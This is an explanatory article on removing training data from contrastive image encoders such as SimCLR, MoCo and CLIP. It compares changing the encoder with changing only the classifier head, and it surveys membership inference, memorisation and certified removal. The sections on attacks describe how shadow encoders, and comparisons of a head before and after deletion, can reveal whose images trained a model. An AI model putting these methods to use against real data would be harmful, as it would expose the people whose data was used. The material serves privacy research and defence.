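# Unlearning in contrastive encoders: removing data from the embeddings instead of the classifier

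## Contrastive encoders and what it means for them to forget

A contrastive encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding can be pictured as a point in space, and training places related inputs close together and unrelated inputs far apart. The encoder does not itself identify what a picture shows. Other systems use the embeddings, which many papers call features, to sort images into categories, search a photo library, or supply the visual part of a larger model.

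Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The reason may be a person's request to remove their photographs, a copyright claim, or the discovery of abusive images in data from the web. Most research on unlearning deals with classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. *Alignment Calibration* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal a year later as *MUC*) pointed out that researchers had overlooked contrastive encoders, and that some of the existing methods do not carry over to them. Certain methods give the unwanted images false labels or move the boundary between two categories, but an encoder trained without labels has no labels or category boundaries to change.

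### Training an encoder without class labels

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the easiest design to follow. For each image in a batch of N, SimCLR makes two altered copies by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it, which gives 2N pictures, or "views". Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair. The task is to pick out each view's partner from all the other views in the batch. The images need no labels, because the only supervision is that two crops came from the same file. In the largest batches, of 8,192 images, there were 16,382 negatives for each positive pair.

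The colour distortion is important because crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. With cropping alone, a network can match them by colour and learn little about what the pictures contain.

The usual training objective is a loss called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, use a form that counts the partner in the denominator along with the negatives. With s for similarity, it is

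$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

If q is the vector for one view, then s₊ is its similarity to its partner's vector, and s₁, s₂, …, s_K are its similarities to the vectors for the K negatives. All the vectors have length one, and each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of them, from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the partner's share of the total score, and the loss is low when that share is close to one.

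Suppose the temperature is 0.5, the similarity to the partner is 0.9, and the similarities to two negatives are 0.1 and 0.0. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0, and the exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The partner's share is 6.05 out of 8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the similarity to the partner falls to 0.6, its exponential drops to 3.32, its share drops to 0.60, and the loss rises to about 0.51. Training changes the encoder's weights to reduce the loss. In the first case, the update pulls q towards its partner in proportion to the remaining share, 0.27, and pushes it away from the two negatives in proportion to their shares, 0.15 and 0.12, so the push away from the nearer negative is stronger.

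In SimCLR, an image is a positive for its own second view and a negative for everything else in the batch. A photograph that somebody wants removed has therefore also helped determine the embeddings of other people's photographs.

In SimCLR's standard setup, the encoder is a common image network called ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 numbers per image. A small extra network, the projection head, compresses these to 128, and the loss applies only to the compressed vector. After training, the developers discard the head and keep the 2,048 numbers as the embedding, because a classifier built on them was more than ten percentage points more accurate than one built on the head's output. In a further test, Chen and colleagues rotated images during training and then tried to recover the angle. They got it right 67.6% of the time from the embedding and 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where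 guessing gives 25%. The embedding therefore holds more information than the vector the loss acts on directly, so an unlearning method that adjusts similarities only at the head's output could plausibly leave information about the removed data in the embedding.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo. Thousands of negatives per batch need a great deal of memory, so MoCo keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches and uses those as negatives. To keep the queued vectors comparable as the encoder changes, MoCo computes them with a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. At each step, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main encoder's. MoCo works with ordinary batches of 256 images. The 2020 version added a SimCLR-style projection head, again for training only, and retuned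 the temperature. Together these changes raised accuracy from 60.6% to 66.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images collected from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N² possible matches between an image and a caption. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The loss is InfoNCE, averaged over both directions, image to caption and caption to image. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space. Unlike SimCLR and MoCo, CLIP keeps these projections after training, because images and text can be compared only in that space. Captions are not class labels, but they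 contain many names of things, so a concept such as "truck" is present in how CLIP places both images and words.

SimCLR and MoCo have no such names to learn from, yet their embeddings also group images by category. This is a little surprising, since two photographs of different trucks form a negative pair and the loss pushes them apart. To explain it, Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a close variant of InfoNCE with a loss that uses labels to leave out same-class negatives. They proved that for C equally large classes the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)). This bound is about 0.007 with 1,000 classes, because so few of the negatives come from the same class, but rises to about 0.6 with ten classes, a much weaker guarantee. They also proved that, for an idealised encoder free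 to place every image anywhere, the label-aware loss is lowest when all images of a class share one point. An encoder trained without labels can therefore still have a fairly clean region for trucks.

### What people do with embeddings

The most common use is to freeze the encoder and use labelled examples to train a linear head, a single layer that turns embeddings into class scores. A linear head on SimCLR's largest network reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start. Other users continue training the encoder itself for a new task, such as finding objects in a scene.

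Search needs no head, because the system embeds the query and returns the stored items with the nearest embeddings. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), a small CLIP-style model ranked a correct caption first for 87% of images, but the correct image first for only 27% of captions.

CLIP also permits zero-shot classification, which requires no labelled examples. To sort pictures into trucks and ferries, a user embeds the two names as short texts with the text encoder and assigns each picture to the text with the nearer embedding. Radford and colleagues matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Encoders also serve as components of larger models, such as the GPT-based models and image generators that Wang and colleagues mention. Removing a category from one classifier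 head changes none of these other uses.

### What counts as forgetting

Work on unlearning divides the training data into a forget set to be removed and a retain set to be kept. Exact unlearning means training a new encoder from scratch on the retain set alone, so the forgotten data has no influence on it. Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights and tries to reach a similar result with less computation. The time saved can be large even on a small dataset. When Wang and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, retraining took 109 minutes for MoCo and 152 for SimCLR, while a short round of further training on the retain set took under two minutes for either. Retraining a model on the scale of CLIP after each deletion request is hardly practical.

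The retrained encoder is nonetheless the usual reference for success. An unlearned encoder should behave like one that never had the data, rather than differ as much as possible from the original. But training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different networks, and there is no single retrained encoder to compare against. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a study of class deletion in labelled classifiers, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) therefore trained ten reference networks with different random seeds. They compared embeddings with a similarity score that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same geometry. Another network retrained without the class, which had therefore forgotten it perfectly, scored on average 0.93 against the ten on retained images but only 0.80 on images of the missing class. A fair test is whether an unlearned model falls within that natural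 spread. Yong and colleagues also proved that a network can match a retrained one in every output and still differ from it in its embeddings, so comparing classifier outputs isn't enough to judge an encoder.

The retrained reference depends heavily on what one removes. Record deletion takes out particular training examples, such as one person's photographs, while class deletion takes out a whole category or concept. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) show the difference in *CoUn* with a labelled classifier on CIFAR-10. When they retrained it without any truck images, it labelled none of the forgotten trucks correctly and classed 69% of them as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships. When they instead removed a random tenth of all images, the retrained classifier still recognised 97.4% of the forgotten trucks, because many other trucks remained in the training data. Low accuracy on the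 forget set is therefore the right result for class deletion in such a classifier, but a sign of damage in record deletion.

In *Contrastive Unlearning*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues accordingly set separate goals for class deletion and record deletion in their labelled classifiers. After class deletion, accuracy on the class should be near zero. After record deletion, accuracy on the forgotten records should equal a retrained model's accuracy on unseen test images. Somebody might still be able to tell that a deleted photograph was in the training data, so researchers also use membership inference, a test for whether a given photograph was in that data.

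The goal of near-zero accuracy on a deleted class does not transfer neatly to an encoder without a head. A classifier retrained without trucks fails to recognize any truck partly because it has no output for them. Training a new head on labelled trucks restores that output, and the embeddings may well let the head identify trucks. Good encoders separate categories they were never trained on. For example, a linear head on SimCLR embeddings from ImageNet reached 95% accuracy on a separate collection of flower species. The sensible target for class deletion in an encoder is therefore the accuracy a new head achieves on an encoder retrained without that class, which can be far above zero.

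The phrase "contrastive unlearning" mostly refers to using a contrastive loss to make a labelled classifier forget, rather than to removing data from a contrastive encoder. CoUn continues training the classifier on only the retain set, with the ordinary classification loss plus a contrastive one. As the representations of the retained images shift, those of the forgotten images move towards the retained clusters they most resemble. Lee and colleagues act on the forgotten images directly. To delete individual records, they push each forgotten image away from retained images of its own class and pull it towards other classes. This reverses the usual contrastive objective, and they call their approach fundamentally different from contrastive learning. *Erase at the Core* (2026) extends this kind of loss to several layers of the network. *WSS-CL* (2025) does nearly the opposite, grouping the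 views of a forgotten image together and pushing them away from retained images. Lee and colleagues also tried their method on a fine-tuned CLIP, but the main results in this literature concern labelled classifiers and are at best indirect evidence about an encoder trained without labels.

### The linear probe

Researchers use a linear probe to test what information an encoder's embeddings contain. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on its embeddings of labelled images, and measure that layer's accuracy on images it has not trained on. After class deletion, they check the accuracy on the forgotten class. If it is high, the class is still what *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) calls linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary in the embedding space still divides it from the rest.

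Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret, because a linear classifier can miss information that a slightly more complex one would find. Van den Oord and colleagues identified speech sounds from embeddings with 64.6% accuracy using a linear classifier and 72.5% after adding one hidden layer. Also, if the probe's labelled training images include the forgotten ones, the probe can fit them directly, which raises its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

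Studies of record deletion usually report the probe's accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and test images. Wang and colleagues measured all three for encoders they had retrained without a random part of CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Retrained encoder | Data removed | Retain set | Forget set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 10% | 89.54 | 88.42 | 87.76 |
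| SimCLR | 10% | 90.87 | 89.68 | 88.94 |
| MoCo | 50% | 85.98 | 83.98 | 83.55 |
| SimCLR | 50% | 87.23 | 85.69 | 85.16 |

Forgotten images score within a point of test images and one to two points below retained ones. Approximate methods, including Wang and colleagues' Alignment Calibration, have to reproduce this pattern. But the differences are small. With a tenth of the data removed, the forget set held 4,500 images, and the gap between retained and forgotten images for MoCo amounts to about 50 of them. An encoder could come close to all three scores while having forgotten very little.

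## The case for changing the encoder, and the case for changing only the classifier

A classifier built on a contrastive encoder has two parts, the encoder and a small head. Often one company trains the encoder on a large unlabelled collection, and a customer then freezes it and trains the head on its own labelled images. When somebody asks for data to be forgotten, a developer could change either part. Changing the head can take less than a second and, for some heads, provably gives the same result as retraining. Changing the encoder takes much longer and, short of full retraining, comes with no such proof. The case for changing it anyway depends on how people use encoders and what embeddings contain.

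### Why a change to one head may not be enough

Unlearning methods that rely on false labels or category boundaries cannot be applied to an encoder trained without labels. This is a fairly narrow reason to treat the encoder separately, because methods that need only a loss, such as raising the loss on the forget set, still apply when InfoNCE replaces the classification loss. Wang and colleagues adapted several of these methods in *Alignment Calibration*.

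A stronger reason to change the encoder is that many classifier heads can use the same one. If ten customers have each trained a head, removing a category from one head leaves the other nine unchanged, and the encoder's owner may not know those nine exist. Image search and CLIP's text prompts don't use these heads, so editing the heads doesn't affect them.

Anyone who receives the embeddings can train a new classifier on them with some labelled examples and very little computation. Edits to the old classifier don't affect the new one, so someone who wants to extract the forgotten information has no reason to use the edited classifier.

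These arguments matter for record deletion only if individual training images leave a trace in the embeddings. Research since 2021 shows that they can, though the size of the trace varies widely between encoders.

### How augmented views reveal a training image

*EncoderMI* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first membership inference attack on contrastive image encoders. Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of different views of the same image. An overfitted encoder gives more similar embeddings to views of a training image than to views of a new one, so unusually similar embeddings suggest that an image was in the training data.

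The attacker can obtain embeddings but not the encoder's weights, and does not know which images trained it. To learn how training images differ from others, the attacker trains a second encoder, called a shadow encoder, on 10,000 images and keeps another 10,000 aside. For each of these 20,000 images, the attacker makes ten augmented views, embeds them with the shadow encoder and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 45 numbers. The attacker then trains a small neural network to separate the two groups using these numbers, sorted from high to low. To test an image, the attacker computes the same 45 numbers with the target encoder, and the network predicts whether the image was in the training data.

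Liu, Qu and colleagues tested this on a MoCo encoder trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Half of the images they tested came from the encoder's training set, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The attack reached 91.4% accuracy when the attacker knew the kind of training images, the network design and the training algorithm, and 86.2% when the attacker knew none of the three. A simple threshold on the average similarity reached 82% to 87%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the full attack reached 88.7% to 96.5%.

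These conditions favoured the attacker. The encoder had gone through a small training set 1,600 times, and the attack became less accurate when the team trained encoders on more images.

The team also tried the attack on CLIP and reported 66% to 75% accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it appears. CLIP's training data is not public, so the "members" were images from Google and Flickr searches that CLIP's developers might have collected. The non-members were pairs of photographs joined into one image. Two random crops of such an image may show mostly different photographs, so their embeddings would probably be less similar whatever data the encoder was trained on.

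The high accuracy reported in 2021 does not hold for all MoCo encoders. In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on three versions of MoCo, each trained on 20,000 images from CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18 network, the attack's accuracy was 50.0% on the first version, 59.2% on the second and 74.7% on the third. Liu, Qu and colleagues had reached 91% on the first version. The two studies differ in their images, the size of their training sets and the attacker's knowledge, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. Sun and colleagues gave the attacker 2,000 real training images to learn from, which should have made the task easier.

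Sun and colleagues concluded that more useful encoders leak more, but their figures support this only loosely. They measured usefulness by classifying each test image by its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. With ResNet-18, this accuracy stayed at 52% between the second and third versions, while the attack gained more than fifteen points. With a small vision transformer, the second version was nine points more accurate than the first but leaked no more.

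More importantly, they found that an attacker may not need to compare views. A classifier trained directly on single embeddings identified members of the third version's training data with 75.5% accuracy for ResNet-18 and 78.8% for the vision transformer, while the view-based attack reached only 62.2%. Liu, Qu and colleagues had found the direct approach useless, with 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Wang and Chen (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Contrastive Learning*, reported that it worked about as well as comparing views. An unlearning method that only makes the views of a forgotten image less similar could therefore defeat the view-based attack but leave a trace that the direct one detects.

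The same risk exists for medical data. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty et al., 2026) tests whether encoders of heart recordings reveal who took part in a study. The attacker combined evidence from many ten-second stretches of one person's recording. People in small or single-hospital groups were the most exposed, and attacks on contrastive encoders were sometimes close to perfect when the attacker had access to embeddings. Larger and more varied training sets reduced the risk considerably. However, the people outside the training set came from other datasets, so the attacker may have recognised a hospital's equipment instead of a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that revealing the hospital is itself a loss of privacy.

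### Memorisation in encoders trained without labels

Membership inference gives a yes-or-no answer about one encoder. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, measured instead how much training on an image changes that image's own embeddings. Their score for an image x is

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[d(g(x'), g(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[d(f(x'), f(x''))\big]$$

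Here x′ and x″ are two random views of the image x, and d is the distance between their embeddings. The encoder f had x in its training data and g did not, and 𝔼 is the average over views and training runs. If the views are 0.9 apart on average without the image in training and 0.5 apart with it, the score is 0.4 before scaling. Both encoders may place the views of an easy image very close together, and then its score is close to zero.

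Training a pair of encoders for every image would take too much compute, so the team tested 5,000 images at a time. On CIFAR-10, both encoders trained on the same 40,000 images. Encoder f also trained on the 5,000 test candidates, and encoder g trained on 5,000 others. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible effect, the candidates averaged 0.34 for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on ImageNet. DINO and the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, gave similar scores, though neither method uses negative pairs. Unusual-looking images had the highest scores.

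Part of the score may have another cause. In a check with a masked autoencoder, images that neither encoder had trained on should have scored near zero but averaged 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the candidates.

The team then tested whether memorisation is useful. They removed either the most memorised images or the same number of random images from a masked autoencoder's training data. Linear probes lost more accuracy without the memorised images, both on CIFAR-10 and on two datasets not used in training. In a larger test, they removed 20,000 images from ImageNet and used the encoder to label every part of a scene. The standard score for this task fell from 45.4 to 43.8 without the memorised images, and to 44.4 without random ones. The difference is small, but it suggests that memorisation helps make embeddings useful, so developers cannot expect better encoders to be free of it.

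CLIP is a partial exception. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) adapted the score to measure how well an image's embedding matches that of its caption. The team trained CLIP-style models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, after shuffling the captions of 500 images. Images with wrong captions had an average score of 0.59, against 0.44 for those with correct ones. Removing up to about 100 of the most memorised pairs made the embeddings more useful than removing random pairs did. After between 400 and 800 removals, removing random pairs worked better, probably because the most memorised pairs now included unusual but correctly captioned images. The text encoder also memorised more than the image encoder, so unlearning that changes only CLIP's image encoder could leave much of the data's influence in place.

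An embedding can also reveal what a training image shows. Meehan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) by embedding a piece of a training photograph's background and looking up the nearest embeddings in a labelled public dataset. If most of those neighbours show, say, a swan, an attacker can infer that the rest of the photograph contained a swan. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues applied this test to three encoders trained without negative pairs, and 20% to 21% of ImageNet images met its criterion for memorisation. But Meehan and colleagues mostly tested the output of the projection head, which developers normally discard, so their own results are weaker evidence about the embeddings that people release.

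### Exact removal from a head

All of these traces come from data that trained the encoder. If the forget set trained only a head on top of a frozen encoder, the encoder contains no trace of it and doesn't need to change. Retraining the head without the forget set is then exact unlearning, and for some heads a much faster method gives the same result.

Ridge regression is the simplest case. It fits a linear head by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, use the fact that such a head depends on its training data only through two sums:

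$$G = \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_i \phi_i y_i^{\top}, \qquad W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} B$$

The vector φᵢ is the embedding of record i, yᵢ is its label, λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and W holds the head's weights. To delete a record, the developer subtracts its terms from the two sums and solves for W again.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, λ is 1, and the three records have embeddings 1, 2 and 2 with labels 1, 1 and 0. Then G is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, B is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the weight is 3/10, or 0.3. Deleting the third record leaves G at 5 and B at 3, so the weight becomes 3/6, or 0.5. Training from scratch on the first two records gives exactly the same weight.

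The method works with any encoder that stays fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested it with several, including DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels. After 1,000 deletions in a row, the head's weights differed from those of a retrained head by less than one part in a billion, which is rounding error, and both heads made the same predictions on all test images. Solving again from the stored sums was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining on 45,000 embeddings.

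Developers also use data to make choices, such as which value of λ to use, and one deletion could reverse such a choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore calculate how much a deletion can change any score, and recheck only the choices close enough for the deletion to reverse. They handled 2,400 deletion requests this way on three datasets, and every result matched that of full retraining.

### Certified removal from a head

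Logistic regression, a common choice for classification, has no such sums. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed an approximate method for it with a formal guarantee. The weights w of the head minimise

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^{\top} x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where xᵢ is now the embedding of record i, ℓ is the loss on that record, and the last term again penalises large weights. At the best weights, w\*, the gradient of L is zero, which means that the pulls of all the records cancel out. Without the deleted record, the remaining pulls add up to −Δ, where Δ is that record's own share of the gradient. The method corrects for this with a single step:

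$$w^{-} = w^{*} + H^{-1} \Delta$$

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the loss on the remaining records curves around w\*. The update is one step of Newton's method, which moves to where the minimum would be if the loss were quadratic. Squared error is quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained weights. With logistic regression, the curvature changes along the way, so the step lands slightly off and leaves a small gradient that full retraining would have brought to zero. Guo and colleagues proved that this gradient's size is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) when no embedding is longer than one. For a million records and a λ of 0.01, the bound is about 0.01.

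Even a small error can reveal that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each record affects just one weight. Retraining without a record sets its weight to zero, so a small but nonzero weight shows that the record was used.

To hide the error, the developer adds a random term bᵀw to the loss when first training the head, with b drawn from a normal distribution. This shifts the best weights by a random amount. A head with a small leftover gradient then looks like a perfectly retrained head that happened to get a slightly different b. The guarantee is that, for any set T of possible heads,

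$$P(\text{removal gives a head in } T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\text{retraining gives a head in } T) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with removal and retraining swapped. Guo and colleagues mostly used an ε of 1, which lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7, and a δ of 0.0001. The leftover errors add up over successive deletions, and once their total passes a limit set by the amount of noise, the developer has to retrain the head. The noise must also be there from the start, so the method cannot certify removal from an ordinary logistic head.

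In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Adding enough noise to allow more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found lower accuracy with certified removal (94.8%) than with exact removal from a ridge head (96.2%).

One Newton step may also be too inaccurate when there are few labelled records relative to the number of embedding dimensions, as is common with new heads. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) examines logistic heads with about as many records as embedding dimensions. When both grow fourfold, the error after one step only halves, while the error after two steps falls to an eighth.

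The guarantee covers only the head. Guo and colleagues assume that the encoder was trained on public data that nobody will ask to remove. But their encoder for the scene photographs was trained on a billion Instagram images, and some of the people who posted those images might want them removed.

When the encoder was trained on private data, the guarantee holds only if that training was differentially private, meaning its developers added enough noise to limit the effect of any single record. The total ε and δ are then the sums of the values for the encoder and the head. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, a private encoder with a certified head reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network that was differentially private throughout.

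This condition is hard to meet for contrastive encoders. Differentially private training limits each record's effect on an update, but in a contrastive batch every image also affects the loss of the others. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues therefore tested private training on a masked autoencoder instead. With ε at 8, a fairly weak guarantee, the average memorisation score fell from 0.31 to 0.11, but the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 34%.

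### Stored embeddings and final labels

Changing only the classifier also has a practical advantage, because it affects only that classifier's users. A photo library may store millions of embeddings, and other customers have fitted their own classifiers to the same embedding space. If the encoder changes, new embeddings may no longer match the stored ones, so the library might have to embed every photo again and the customers might have to retrain their classifiers.

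Those users may also be unlikely to detect the trace in the encoder if they see only the classifier's output. Liu, Qu and colleagues tried three existing attacks through a classifier built on their MoCo encoder. On CIFAR-10 these reached 53% to 55%, against 91% for the attack on the embeddings. Stronger attacks may do better, but these results are evidence that returning only a classifier's output can hide much of what embeddings reveal.

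It does not protect a person whose data trained the head itself if somebody has copies of the head from before and after the deletion. The difference between the copies comes from the deleted records, so it can reveal which records they were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on small ridge heads that they had deliberately overfitted. Given one deleted record and one other record, an attacker with both versions of the head could pick out the deleted one 99.98% of the time. With only the new head, the attacker did no better than guessing. Having the head return only labels made the attack less successful on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

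### What deleting a class score leaves in place

The simplest way to delete a class by changing only the classifier is to remove the output that scores it. The classifier can then never predict that class, so its accuracy on the forget set is zero. But the encoder is unchanged, so any linear probe of the embeddings gives the same result as before.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues present this as a special case of a more general proposition, which extends Yong and colleagues' result from matching outputs to any score computed from outputs. Given any model that passes a test of its outputs, one can add a copy of the original model's hidden features to its hidden layer and connect the copy to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same, so the new model still passes the test, yet a linear probe of its hidden layer can recover everything it could recover from the original. A score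 based on outputs alone therefore cannot prove that a network has forgotten something internally, though the proposition does not show that any particular unlearning method retains information in this way.

One practical example is a ResNet-18 trained on labelled data and containing a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. Editing a single layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the earlier layers still contained the pattern, and one to ten steps of further training brought the attack back.

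An ordinary classifier's hidden layer may stay private, but a contrastive encoder's last hidden layer is the embedding, which its owner distributes. Even if the embeddings matched those of a retrained encoder, the earlier layers might not have changed, and anyone with the weights could examine them.

### Which part to change

The right place to remove data depends on which part of the system it trained and on what other people can obtain.

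| What the forget set trained | What others receive | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the head | Labels, embeddings or weights | The head, through retraining or through exact or certified removal |
| The encoder | The encoder's weights | The encoder |
| The encoder | Embeddings, but not weights | The encoder, or at least the embeddings before release |
| The encoder | Only labels from a head | The encoder to remove the data's influence, or the head to stop it from naming a class |

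If the developer trained both the encoder and the classifier on the deleted records, the developer has to change the encoder first and then retrain the classifier on the new embeddings of the remaining records.

The last row of the table is the hardest to settle because it depends on the purpose of the request. If the aim is to stop a service from labelling pictures with a certain category, deleting the class score is enough. If a person wants their photographs to have no further influence, no change to the classifier can achieve that. Hiding the embeddings may protect that person for now, but the trace of the photographs will be available again if the owner starts selling embeddings or releases the encoder.

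## Making the encoder resemble one retrained without the records

An owner who changes an encoder's weights to delete records has to decide how far to change them. The usual standard is an encoder retrained without those records, and *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) also uses this as its ideal.

This standard rules out forgetting too much as well as too little. A good encoder places two views of a photograph fairly close together even if it never trained on that photograph. If an unlearning method pushed the views of a deleted photograph far apart, the encoder would treat it differently from photographs it had never seen, and an attacker who noticed could infer that the owner had deleted it.

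Training the reference at full scale takes a lot of computation. Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026), in *SALMUBench*, trained two CLIP models from scratch on about 400 million captioned images. One of them also trained on 60,000 pairs linking computer-generated faces to invented names, phone numbers and other personal details. Training took about 65 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The model with the extra pairs reached 64% accuracy in zero-shot classification of ImageNet, and the model without them reached 63%. General accuracy therefore can't show whether an encoder has forgotten such a small share of its data, so a useful comparison has to involve the deleted records.

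People who use a published CLIP model may not have its training data, and without it they cannot retrain the model. Most experiments on record deletion therefore use small encoders that researchers can retrain in two or three hours.

### Four methods adapted from classifiers

Wang and colleagues adapted four methods from labelled classifiers by replacing cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting labels, with InfoNCE. In the table, L_retain and L_forget are the InfoNCE losses on the retain set and the forget set, w is the encoder's weights, and λ sets the strength of a penalty.

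| Method | What the update minimises |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | L_retain |
| Gradient ascent | −L_forget |
| NegGrad | L_retain − L_forget |
| ℓ1-sparsity | L_retain + λ × (sum of the absolute values of w) |

Fine-tuning continues training for ten passes through the retain set, compared with 800 in the original training. The loss no longer pulls together the views of a forgotten photograph, so their similarity may fade as the weights change. ℓ1-sparsity does the same but also drives many weights towards zero, since a simpler network may keep less detail about individual images.

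Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. In the earlier InfoNCE example, training pulled a view towards its partner (similarity 0.9) with strength 0.27 and pushed it away from two negatives (similarities 0.1 and 0.0) with strengths 0.15 and 0.12. Gradient ascent reverses the pull and both pushes. If one step changes the similarities by exactly these amounts, the partner's similarity falls to 0.63, the negatives' similarities rise to 0.25 and 0.12, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.60.

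The next step is larger because the partner's share of the total score has dropped to 0.55, so ascent now pushes it away with a strength of 0.45. Ascent speeds up as the loss rises, unlike ordinary training, which slows down as the loss falls, and nothing in the formula indicates what the loss of a retrained encoder would be. In this example the loss can climb to about 4.7, where the two views of the photograph have opposite embeddings and both negatives have the same embedding as one of the views.

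A real update also can't adjust three similarities separately, because it changes weights that the encoder uses for every image. Raising the loss on one photograph can therefore damage the embeddings of others. NegGrad is meant to limit this damage by also lowering the loss on the retain set. With gradient ascent alone, the developer has to use very small steps or stop early.

A developer can also train CLIP to match an unwanted image with a different caption, either random or written for the purpose. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* describes this as a typical alternative to gradient ascent. The method is a little odd by the standard of retraining, because a retrained model would never have learned the false caption either.

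### Removing a photograph's effect as a negative

Gradient ascent on the forget set acts on a photograph's own matching task, but it does not reverse the effect the photograph had on retained images when it served as a negative for them earlier in training.

Suppose the photograph to be deleted is the negative with a similarity of 0.1, and the view comes from somebody else's photograph. Removing that negative raises the partner's share from 0.73 to 0.86 and lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.15. The push away from the remaining negative grows from 0.12 to 0.14.

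*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduced a method called ECIF, which estimates both effects without retraining. It uses the same kind of correction as certified removal from a logistic head:

$$w^{-} \approx w + H^{-1}\,\nabla_w (P + N)$$

Here w is the current weights, H is the Hessian, P is the loss on the deleted record's own matching tasks, and N estimates how much the record, as a negative, adds to the other records' losses. P is easy to separate from the rest of the loss, but N is harder because the record appears inside the same logarithm as the other negatives, so ECIF uses a first-order approximation.

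The fall in the loss is approximately the deleted negative's share of the total score. In the example, this share is 1.22 out of 8.27, or 0.15, close to the true fall of 0.16. The preprint's formula has this fraction upside down, which would give 6.8, far more than the entire loss. It isn't clear which version the experiments used.

The experiments compared ECIF with retraining on a CLIP model adapted to recognise aircraft, food or flowers from a few examples. After a random tenth of these examples was removed, ECIF's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of retraining on all three datasets, and the update took at most a tenth of the time. This is weak evidence of forgetting, partly because "retraining" meant repeating the adaptation, not training CLIP again. On the food photographs, the retrained model also reached 84.8% to 84.9% whether the removed examples were random, valuable or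 harmful, so almost any reasonable update would have matched it. The theoretical bound on ECIF's error applies only to convex losses, which have no local minima above the global minimum, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

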